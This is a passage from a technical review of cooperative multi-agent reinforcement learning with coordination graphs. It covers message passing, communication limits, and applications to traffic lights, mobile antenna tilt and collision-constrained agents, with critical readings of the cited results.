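Agents can also take turns to choose and announce their actions. Ding and colleagues record who needs to know whose action in an action dependency graph. To reach the global optimum, each agent must know the action of every earlier agent that shares an edge in the coordination graph with it or with any later agent, which is the same condition given with variable elimination. All other earlier actions affect only parts of the team's value that the agent and its successors cannot change. The proof works backwards from the last agent, which can respond optimally with the information it has. The agent before it can therefore choose on the assumption that the last agent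 will do so, and so on back to agent 1.

In an example from Ding and colleagues, three agents in a line, 1–2–3, earn 2 if all play action 0 and 1.2 if all play action 1. If agent 2 copies agent 1 and agent 3 copies agent 2, agent 1 only has to compare 2 with 1.2, and it chooses 0. If agents 1 and 3 instead choose first, without knowing each other's action, and agent 2 sees both, the team can get stuck at 1.2, because neither outer agent gains by switching alone. The condition rules out this arrangement. It requires agent 3 to know agent 1's action, because agent 1 shares an edge with agent 2, which chooses later.

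On a line of eight agents, each agent needs only the previous agent's action, so the team sends seven messages, each containing one action. On a complete graph, every agent needs all the earlier actions, which takes 28 messages. Both counts are far below 280, but the last agent has to wait for the other seven to choose. The theorem also assumes that every agent sees the full state, so these counts leave out any messages needed to share observations.

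The best order is the reverse of a good elimination order. In a star, the hub should choose first, so that each outer agent needs only the hub's action. Ding and colleagues fill the order greedily from last place to first, keeping the set of required actions as small as possible at each step. They prove that a table-based version of their algorithm reaches the global optimum in finitely many steps if the condition holds and there are no ties.

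They tested this version on one-step games with star, ring, tree and mesh graphs, each with several joint actions that no agent could improve on alone. Agents with sparse or complete dependencies reached the optimum, while agents that didn't know the others' actions often got stuck. The benefits were smaller when each agent saw only part of the state. In a simulation of nine traffic lights, passing on actions sped up learning but otherwise helped only slightly. On the StarCraft map *MMM2*, sparse dependencies improved QMIX, but complete dependencies made it worse, perhaps because the agents needed more experience to learn from so many inputs. The guarantee does not cover the traffic or StarCraft tests. An announced action also carries some information about what the sender has seen, which may account for some of the improvement.

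### Withholding and shortening messages

Wang and colleagues' 2019 method, nearly decomposable Q-functions (NDQ), lets agents act alone most of the time and send a message when it would help. A network writes a separate message for each teammate, three numbers long in the StarCraft tests. Training adds two terms to the usual error. One favours messages that reduce uncertainty about the receiver's best action. The other charges for each number in a message:

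cost = β μ² / 2

Here μ is the number's average value before NDQ adds random noise to the message, and β sets the size of the penalty. Numbers that don't help the receiver shrink towards zero. The sender leaves them out, and the receiver uses zeros in their place.

A task with three sensors in a row shows how a message can help. Locating a target takes two sensors, and each scan lowers the team's reward by 5. Sensors 1 and 2 can always find a target worth 20. Half of the time, sensors 2 and 3 can find another worth 30, but sensor 1 cannot see whether it is there. Without messages, sensor 1 scans every time, and the reward is 15 when the second target is present and 10 when it is not, or 12.5 on average. QMIX learned this policy. If sensor 3 tells sensor 1 when not to scan, the average rises to 15.

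With β = 0.001, NDQ learned to send only this message. With β = 1 it sent nothing, and with β = 0.00001 sensor 2 sent sensor 1 the same information as sensor 3 did. The team needs only one of its six one-way links, which explains why dropping 80 per cent of the messages did no harm.

Wang and colleagues also tested NDQ on six StarCraft maps, where they made coordination harder by reducing the units' sight range from 9 to 2. Dropping 80 per cent of the messages again made little difference, but win rates fell sharply when the agents dropped all of them. So the remaining messages were useful, unlike those in the HIBCG battles, where removing every message changed nothing. The paper calls the numbers in a message bits, but they are real numbers such as 5.24, so each would take several binary digits to send.

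Bandwidth-constrained variational message encoding (BVME) instead limits the length of every message. In *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025) add it to GACG, the method that learns a graph from groups of agents. During training, BVME adds noise to the messages and penalizes the information in them, much as HIBCG later did. The noise hides small details, so the agents learn to use the few numbers in each message for what matters most.

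The table compares GACG, using messages 30 per cent as long as an observation, with BVME, using messages 5 per cent as long (83 per cent shorter). The table's entries are win rates in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| StarCraft map | GACG, 30% | BVME, 5% |
|---|---|---|
| *3s5z* | 86.8 | 91.6 |
| *8m_vs_9m* | 78.8 | 84.1 |

The map *3s5z* is a weak test of communication, because QMIX won 89.7 per cent of games on it without any messages in the HIBCG study. BVME helped much less on DICG's complete graph, where it made no difference on *3s5z* and raised the win rate on *8m_vs_9m* from 80 to 82 per cent.

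It is also unclear how much traffic BVME would save on a real network. According to the published equations, it compresses the vector an agent obtains after combining its neighbours' information, so traffic on the links shrinks by the same proportion only if the agents exchange equally short vectors in any earlier rounds. GACG's edges also depend on the current observations of both agents, so either the agents or a central program must collect information before deciding who should communicate.

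A simpler option is to compress messages after agents produce them. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) does this with the discrete cosine transform, which is also used in JPEG compression. The receiver restores each message to its original length, with some loss of detail, so the agents' networks can stay the same size.

### One recipient at a time

In large teams, the number of links matters more than the length of the messages. A hundred agents have 9,900 possible one-way links. *Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ExpoComm, which uses a fixed schedule to spread information through the whole team instead of learning which links are useful.

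The agents form a numbered circle. In the version that uses the fewest messages, each agent sends one message per time step, first to the agent one place ahead, then to the one two places ahead, then four, and so on. The number of agents that a piece of information has reached can double at every step, so it takes three steps to reach eight agents and seven to reach 100. With 100 agents, this version uses 100 messages per step, while a second version, in which each agent sends to all these recipients at every step, uses 700.

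Agents act on messages from earlier steps instead of waiting for new ones, so information from a distant teammate may be several steps old. Each agent remembers past messages, and an additional training task teaches it to reconstruct the state of the whole environment from them. Acting on old messages is reasonable for slow changes, but it cannot replace max-plus when two hunters have to decide whether to attack at the same moment.

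The next table shows results on infrastructure maintenance as percentages measured against rules written by experts. The random graphs use the same memory and training task as ExpoComm, so the comparison isolates the effect of the schedule.

| Task | QMIX, no messages | Random graph, one recipient | ExpoComm, one recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents, correlated components | 24.8 | 34.6 | 43.8 |
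| 50 agents, wind farm | 62.5 | 63.0 | 64.7 |
| 100 agents, correlated components | −40.2 | −65.1 | 19.2 |
| 100 agents, wind farm | 65.6 | 66.7 | 65.3 |

ExpoComm helped most when the components were correlated, perhaps because one agent's observation then gives information about the others' components. Results in that setting varied widely between runs, and QMIX with 100 agents had a standard deviation of 96. On the wind farm, neither the messages nor the schedule made much difference.

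### Lost, late and missing messages

If a network loses 1 per cent of messages at random, all 280 messages in the first example arrive in 6 per cent of decisions. Losing a max-plus message need not be serious, because the receiver can reuse the previous one from the same sender. On a tree, the loss only delays the result.

Stopping too early can do more damage. In the chain of agents 4–2–1–3, max-plus needs three rounds to find the best joint action, worth 10. After one round, agent 2 chooses action 0, agents 3 and 4 choose action 1, and agent 1 is indifferent. The team then earns 7 whatever agent 1 does, because the other agents' plans don't fit together. On graphs with cycles, however, running more rounds does not always help.

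Permanent failures are harder to handle. *Robust Probabilistic Inference in Distributed Systems* (2012) found that sum-product, which sums over values where max-product maximises, can fail badly when communication is unreliable or a node stops working.

Agents that learn to communicate can also learn to cope with lost messages. *Message-Dropout* (2019) randomly removes messages during training so that agents learn to act without some of them. When half of the links failed in tests, these agents did better than agents trained with perfect communication and agents trained with no communication. When all the links failed, the agents that had never used messages did best. A team that may lose contact completely therefore needs a good policy for acting alone.

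The effect of losing messages also depends on the task. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) describes a speaker that directs a listener to a target. The pair still learned an effective policy when a quarter of the messages were lost, possibly because the listener could keep moving in the same direction until the next message arrived.

Other methods use predictions in place of missing messages. In *Planning Not to Talk* (2022), agents that lose contact simulate their teammates, using a joint policy agreed in advance and a model of the environment, and correct the simulation when contact returns. The planner also looks for joint policies in which the agents depend little on one another. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) considers message loss rates from 60 per cent to above 90 per cent.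 At 60 per cent, an agent with seven teammates receives all seven messages in fewer than one step in 600, so it has to predict missing messages in almost every step.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) describes DACOM, in which agents learn how long to wait for late messages before acting, and TMC, which stores earlier messages to use when new ones fail to arrive. In *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023), agents sharing a channel choose the length of their messages. Longer messages carry more information but are more likely to collide and be lost. None of these experiments with learned messages ran max-plus on learned payoffs, so they do not show how much message loss a deep coordination graph can tolerate.

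### Training with messages and acting without them

A team could also use joint values or messages during training and then distil the result into policies that need no communication. Distillation trains a simpler model to reproduce the choices or values of a more capable one. QTRAN does something similar when it fits separate utilities to a central Q-function. In a method by Böhmer, Rashid and Whiteson, a central learner searches for good joint actions by improving one agent's action at a time, while independent Q-learners train on the same stored experience.

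Distillation can remove messages that serve only to find a joint action. If two hunters can both see the prey and each other, each can learn to attack in that situation, even if the team first needed a payoff function to discover that attacking together earns a higher reward. But distillation cannot replace messages that carry information the recipient can't observe. If only agent 1 can see which of two doors is open, then however good agent 2's teacher was, agent 2 has to guess unless agent 1 tells it.

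QTRAN's results on the two hunting tasks from Böhmer and colleagues fit this distinction. QTRAN learned to hunt in pairs but gained nothing when the hunters needed to know what a distant teammate saw. Böhmer and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that DCG's payoffs could also make central learners of this kind more efficient.

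## Do the methods work in traffic control, mobile networks and tasks with safety limits?

Researchers have tried coordination graphs on traffic lights, mobile phone antennas and moving agents that must avoid collisions. All the experiments described here ran in simulation. The table shows how each study turned its problem into a graph.

| | Traffic lights | Antennas | Moving agents |
|---|---|---|---|
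| Agent | A junction | The antenna of one cell | One of the moving agents |
| Actions | Safe combinations of green lights | 16 tilt angles | 25 combinations of forces |
| Edges | Junctions joined by a road | Antennas that can interfere | Every pair |
| Reward | −1 for each car that does not move | Logarithm of the average data rate in each cell | Coverage of landmarks, with a separate penalty for collisions |
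| Largest team | 15 | 207 | 10 |

### Traffic lights

If the road from junction 1 to junction 2 is full, a green light at junction 1 for cars heading that way is useless unless junction 2 lets cars leave the road. Kuyer, Whiteson and colleagues (2008), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Urban Traffic Control Using Coordination Graphs*, used max-plus to coordinate neighbouring junctions in such situations. The fullest account of the experiments is Kuyer's master's thesis, *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning and Coordination for Urban Traffic Control using Coordination Graphs*.

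There are too many arrangements of cars to list in a table, so the junctions learn values for individual cars. Each value estimates a car's future waiting time, given its position on an approach road and the combination of light settings at that junction and a neighbouring one. The payoff for two neighbouring junctions is the sum of these values over the cars currently on their approach roads. The junctions then run three rounds of max-plus at every time step.

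Kuyer compared this method with two earlier ones that also learn values for single cars but let each junction choose alone. One uses only the car's position, and the other also records whether the next road is congested. The table gives the share of cars standing still at the end of the simulation, followed by the number of cars waiting to enter the network, averaged over ten runs. Traffic was heavy in all five cases.

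| Network and traffic | Max-plus | Position only | Position and congestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 junctions, every car crosses two | 15% / 0 | 47% / 483 | 34% / 303 |
| 4 junctions, every car crosses at least two | 9% / 0 | 92% / 9,260 | 55% / 3,967 |
| 15 junctions, cars cross to the opposite side | 22% / 0 | 44% / 4,097 | 41% / 895 |
| 15 junctions, every car crosses at least two | 19% / 0 | 81% / 9,007 | 86% / 9,898 |
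| 15 junctions, occasional bursts of 2,000 cars | 19% / 1,370 | 89% / 94,263 | 68% / 56,718 |

Average waiting times are less informative because they leave out cars that never arrive. With four junctions, for example, the position-only method had a lower average than the method with congestion data, even though it had more than twice as many cars stuck outside.

Coordination did not help when many trips were local, meaning that the car crossed only one junction. On the network of three junctions with random destinations, a fifth of the trips were local, and max-plus did no better than the position-only method. With bursts of traffic on the same network, max-plus did slightly worse. On the network of 15 junctions with random destinations, all three methods performed almost identically. In these cases the queues formed on the roads into the network, where a single junction can deal with them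 alone.

The large differences in the table are therefore between flowing and gridlocked traffic. They show that coordination can prevent gridlock, but not how much time it would save on an ordinary day. The experiments also don't separate the effect of max-plus from that of learning values for pairs of settings, because only the new method used either. Kuyer did not test it against fixed timings designed by engineers, which can also produce a run of green lights along a main road.

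The thesis lists several simplifications in the settings that Kuyer and colleagues describe as realistic. The junctions detect every car, sending messages carries no penalty, and traffic patterns stay the same throughout a simulation. There are no pedestrians, accidents or illegally parked cars. Max-plus also ran as one central program.

### One payoff function for many pairs of junctions

*Coordinated Deep Reinforcement Learners for Traffic Light Control* (Van der Pol and Oliehoek, 2016) replaced the values for single cars with a deep Q-network. The network's input is a grid marking which road positions contain a car, so it can take account of a whole queue at once. This matters because whether a car can move depends on the car in front, which a sum of values for single cars cannot take into account. *Video Demo* (Van der Pol and Oliehoek, 2016) contrasts the two approaches.

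The actions are again the legal light settings. The reward combines several penalties, including those for delay, emergency stops and frequent switching of the lights. Instead of training on a large network, the method uses transfer planning:

1. Train a Q-network on a small problem with two junctions, with one output for each combination of their settings.
2. Use this network as the payoff function for every similar pair of junctions in a larger network.
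3. Run max-plus on the larger network to choose the settings.

A four-by-four grid of junctions has 24 edges, but if all the pairs are alike, the agents need to learn only one payoff function, which can be learned on two junctions and copied to every edge. How well this works depends on how closely the two-junction problem resembles the grid. Two isolated junctions receive cars at a steady rate, whereas a junction inside a grid receives them in groups released by its neighbours. Adding up the copies can also distort the total. If the reward in the two-junction problem covers all the delay at both junctions, the sum counts the delay at a junction with four neighbours four times and the delay at a corner junction only twice. Kok and Vlassis avoid this by dividing each agent's reward among its edges.

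Later work on traffic still uses the idea. *Multi Agent Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Different Traffic Demands*, a thesis from Delft, applies several coordination algorithms together with transfer learning to networks of junctions. In 2025, Ding and colleagues used coordination graphs to work out which agents need to know one another's actions, and tested the method on traffic signal control, among other tasks. They argue that max-plus can be too slow for real-time decisions on dense graphs. This is less of a problem for road networks, because a junction rarely has more than four neighbours.

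### Antenna angles in mobile networks

A mobile network antenna that points too high interferes with neighbouring cells, while one that points too low leaves users at the edge of its own cell without a signal. Bouton, Farooq and colleagues at the telecommunications company Ericsson worked on this problem in *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mobile Networks* (2021). Each base station has three cells, each with an agent that sets the downward tilt of its antenna to a whole number of degrees from 0 to 15. With 207 cells, there are about 10²⁴⁹ joint actions.

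Each agent observes four numbers that summarise how strong its users' signals are compared with interference and noise. A single neural network computes each edge's payoff from the observations of the two cells it connects. Training uses Kok and Vlassis's edge update, which splits each cell's reward equally among its edges. Max-plus runs for at most 40 rounds, and if the messages start to oscillate, the program picks the best joint action in the repeating cycle.

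Bouton and colleagues compared this method with six others:

- the same method with a separate network for every edge;
- independent deep Q-learners with separate networks;
- independent deep Q-learners that share one network;
- QMIX;
- a search that tries all 16 tilts of one antenna while the others stay fixed;
- a search that tries all 256 combinations for each connected pair, then runs max-plus on the results.

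The experiments used Ericsson's own simulator, with 1,000 users and networks of 6 to 207 cells. Each learning method had 10,000 interactions with the simulator and five runs. With 27 cells, both versions with payoffs earned more reward than all the alternatives and learned faster. The version with one shared network stayed ahead at every larger size, by a wide margin with 207 cells. The version with separate networks lost its advantage in the largest networks, but was still improving when training stopped.

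The most useful comparison is with the independent learners that share a neural network, because both methods pool experience from all the cells. The gap between the two methods grew with the size of the mobile network, so parameter sharing alone cannot explain the result. However, some of the gain may come from extra information, because each payoff uses observations from two cells.

In the network of 27 cells, the worst-served tenth of users had about the same data rates under every method, and only users above roughly the worst-served fifth saw an improvement.

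### What the antenna problem leaves out

The discount factor in these experiments was 0, so the agents learned only the immediate effect of a tilt. The simulator also moved the users after every change. The task is therefore closer to finding one good set of angles than to controlling a network over time, and it avoids the difficulty of splitting future rewards.

Even the immediate reward is not exactly a sum over pairs. A user's data rate grows with

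log₂(1 + signal / (interference + noise))

Suppose the signal is 8, the noise is 1, and each of two neighbouring antennas adds 1 to the interference if it points too high. The formula gives 3.17 with no interference, 2.32 with one antenna interfering and 1.87 with both. The first interfering antenna therefore lowers the value by 0.85 and the second by a further 0.45, but separate payoffs for the two neighbours would subtract the same amount for each. The results suggest that this kind of error is small enough to tolerate.

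With 78 cells, a graph based on interference, a denser graph and a tree all led to similar rewards, and the tree ran fastest. A complete graph, which has 3,003 edges, did not produce a good solution. This may be partly because each edge then receives only a 77th of each cell's reward, and most of that reward is unrelated to the other cell on the edge.

Engineers can inspect the learned payoffs. The payoff was low for one pair of antennas when both pointed high and interfered, and for another pair when both pointed down and left a gap in coverage. A mixing network such as QMIX's doesn't provide a payoff table for each pair of antennas. Bouton and colleagues ran max-plus centrally, but they suggest that base stations could send the messages over their existing links.

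A later Ericsson paper, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Q-Networks for Antenna Tuning* (2023), uses a graph neural network to share information between neighbouring base stations instead of putting payoffs on edges. Its graph is therefore closer to a communication graph than to a coordination graph. The method controls transmission power as well as tilt. It learns from the performance of the whole network, so nobody has to divide the reward among cells or edges.

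### Separate values for the task and the limit

A designer may want agents to do a task well while keeping collisions, energy use or network traffic below a limit. The usual approach subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward, but changing the penalty then means training again. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues instead give each pair of agents two Q-functions, one for the task and one for the constraint. They add them when the agents act:

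Q = Q(task) + λ Q(constraint)

The multiplier λ sets how much the constraint counts, and the designer can change it after training. In the paper's example, action A scores 10 on the task and −5 on the constraint, while action B scores 9 and −1.

| Multiplier | Action A | Action B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | A |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 | B |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | B |

The choice changes at λ = 0.25, where both actions are worth 8.75. For a whole team, the agents compute such a table for every pair of agents and run max-sum on the sums.

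The task function learns by ordinary Q-learning. The constraint function estimates how many collisions will follow if the pair takes a given action now and always takes the best actions for the task afterwards. If it assumed instead that the pair would do everything to avoid collisions, it would make risky actions look too safe. But agents with a high multiplier do avoid collisions later, so the estimates tend to exaggerate the danger. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues propose a version that takes λ as an input and learns the right values for each setting, but have not tested it.

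### Tests with three to ten agents

In the experiments, agents had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks on a square. Max-sum ran for ten rounds with a damping factor of 0.3. The baselines were independent Q-learning, QMIX, DCG, MAPPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. MAPPO adjusts each agent's policy directly, and MAPPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier that it learns during training and cannot change afterwards. Each baseline therefore needed a new training run for every balance between coverage and safety.

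The table gives the percentage of landmarks covered, followed by the average number of colliding pairs per step. For DCG and MAPPO, it shows the setting with the highest coverage. All figures are averages over two runs.

| Agents | New method, λ = 0 | New method, λ = 1 | DCG | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47.6 / 0.006 | 17.5 / 0.003 | 24.2 / 0.032 | 10.9 / 0.008 |
| 4 | 37.5 / 0.024 | 26.8 / 0.010 | 24.7 / 0.086 | 10.6 / 0.016 |
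| 6 | 33.3 / 0.041 | 28.7 / 0.029 | 24.2 / 0.143 | 7.2 / 0.018 |
| 10 | 27.1 / 0.122 | 21.8 / 0.053 | 22.4 / 0.227 | 17.4 / 0.039 |

Raising the multiplier λ reduces collisions but also reduces coverage. With ten agents, raising it from 0 to 1 cut collisions by more than half and lowered coverage by about five percentage points. At λ = 10, collisions fell to 0.016, but the agents covered almost nothing.

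Amaya-Corredor and colleagues write that their method beats every baseline at any given level of safety. With three or four agents, some setting of the multiplier λ does beat each baseline on both coverage and collisions, but this is no longer true with ten agents. There, MAPPO covered 17.4 per cent with 0.039 collisions, while the new method had more collisions at λ = 1 and covered only 12.2 per cent at λ = 2. One version of MAPPO-Lagrangian also remained unbeaten, though its two runs differed widely. The paper's text mentions coverage of 70 to 82 per cent for three agents, but its detailed results never exceed 47.6 per cent.

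Most of the advantage over DCG must come from differences other than the constraint. At λ = 0, where the constraint function has no influence, the team of three already covered twice as many landmarks as DCG with less than a fifth of the collisions. The new method also, for example, rewards each pair for what its two agents add to the team's coverage, and it explores by adding noise to the payoffs before max-sum, so that the agents still coordinate while they explore.

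Two details make collisions easier to avoid in the larger teams. The agents get smaller as the team grows beyond four, to prevent overcrowding. According to the appendix, training also penalises any pair closer than 0.2, whereas the tests count a collision only if two agents overlap. Ten agents overlap only at distances below about 0.10, so the training penalty includes a safety margin.

### A limit of zero

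The method trades collisions against coverage and does not enforce a limit. The target in the experiments was zero collisions, which no setting reached. With this target, the multiplier can only rise during training, because each collision raises it and nothing lowers it.

The proof that the multiplier converges to its best value also requires a policy that stays strictly below the limit. No such policy exists in the experiments, which set the limit at zero collisions, so the theorem does not cover them. It could apply to a higher limit, such as one collision in 100 steps.

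The effect of a given multiplier also depends on team size. Each agent's contribution to coverage counts once for every pair it belongs to, which is twice in a team of three and nine times in a team of ten, while a collision counts only once. This may explain why λ = 1 reduced coverage by 30 percentage points with three agents but by only five with ten. A designer would have to choose the multiplier again for each team size.

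### Four sources of error

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues bound the difference between the learned Q-function for the task and the true one by the sum of four terms:

β/(1 − γ) + ε/(1 − γ) + sampling error + network error

Here β measures the error from splitting the value into pairs, and ε the error from coordinating the pairs' actions. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of samples. The network error arises because a neural network can't represent the values exactly. More edges or larger groups can reduce β, but they give the network more to learn and usually add cycles, which make max-sum less accurate.

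The bound is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how much reward is lost. With the discount factor γ of 0.99 used in the experiments, a β of only 0.01 allows an error of 1 in the Q-function. The paper's bound on the resulting loss of reward is 2/(1 − γ) times that error, or 200.

### Do agents affect each other's movements?

The theory assumes that agents do not affect each other's movements. This is true in the test task, where agents can pass through each other and only receive a penalty. Real robots collide or block each other's way, so a pair's next positions can depend on a third robot that the pair's Q-function does not include.

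The paper lists warehouse robots among the cases that meet the assumption. But a robot that stops in a narrow aisle blocks the one behind it, so it affects movement and not just reward. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that physical rebounds and shared resources break the assumption and increase β, but they have not yet tested such a task.

The rewards in the test do not fit the theory exactly either. If agent 3 is already on a landmark, agent 1 adds nothing by going there, so the reward for agents 1 and 2 depends on an agent they do not observe. With three or more agents, the pairs' rewards do not add up to the team's reward. The paper treats this difference as part of β.

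### When each pair learns from its own maximum

Even if movements are independent and rewards split perfectly, each pair's learning target is still flawed because it uses the best next action for that pair alone. Both agents also belong to other pairs, for which a different action may be better.

The effect appears in the earlier example, where agents 1 and 3 can each place a request but agent 2 can serve only one. Pairs 1–2 and 2–3 each learn that a request is worth 4.5, so together they value two requests at 9 instead of 4.5. If each request reduces the team's reward by 1, agents 1 and 3 will both place one. The team then earns 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, when a single request would have earned 3.5.

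Max-sum cannot correct this when the agents act. The graph 1–2–3 is a tree, so max-sum is exact and finds the joint action with the highest total, but here the total itself is wrong.

The example also shows a gap in the proof of the error bound. The proof includes the error from taking separate maxima in ε, and the paper then sets ε to zero for trees because max-sum is exact on them. The bound would then be too small to cover the error of 4.5 in this example. Elsewhere, the paper counts the same error in β, and the bound is valid only if β includes it.

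Sparse cooperative Q-learning reduces the problem by using the whole team's best joint action in the learning target, so only one of the two pairs gets credit for agent 2's next action. But each pair's values then depend on what the rest of the team does, and the proof that every pair converges on its own would no longer apply.
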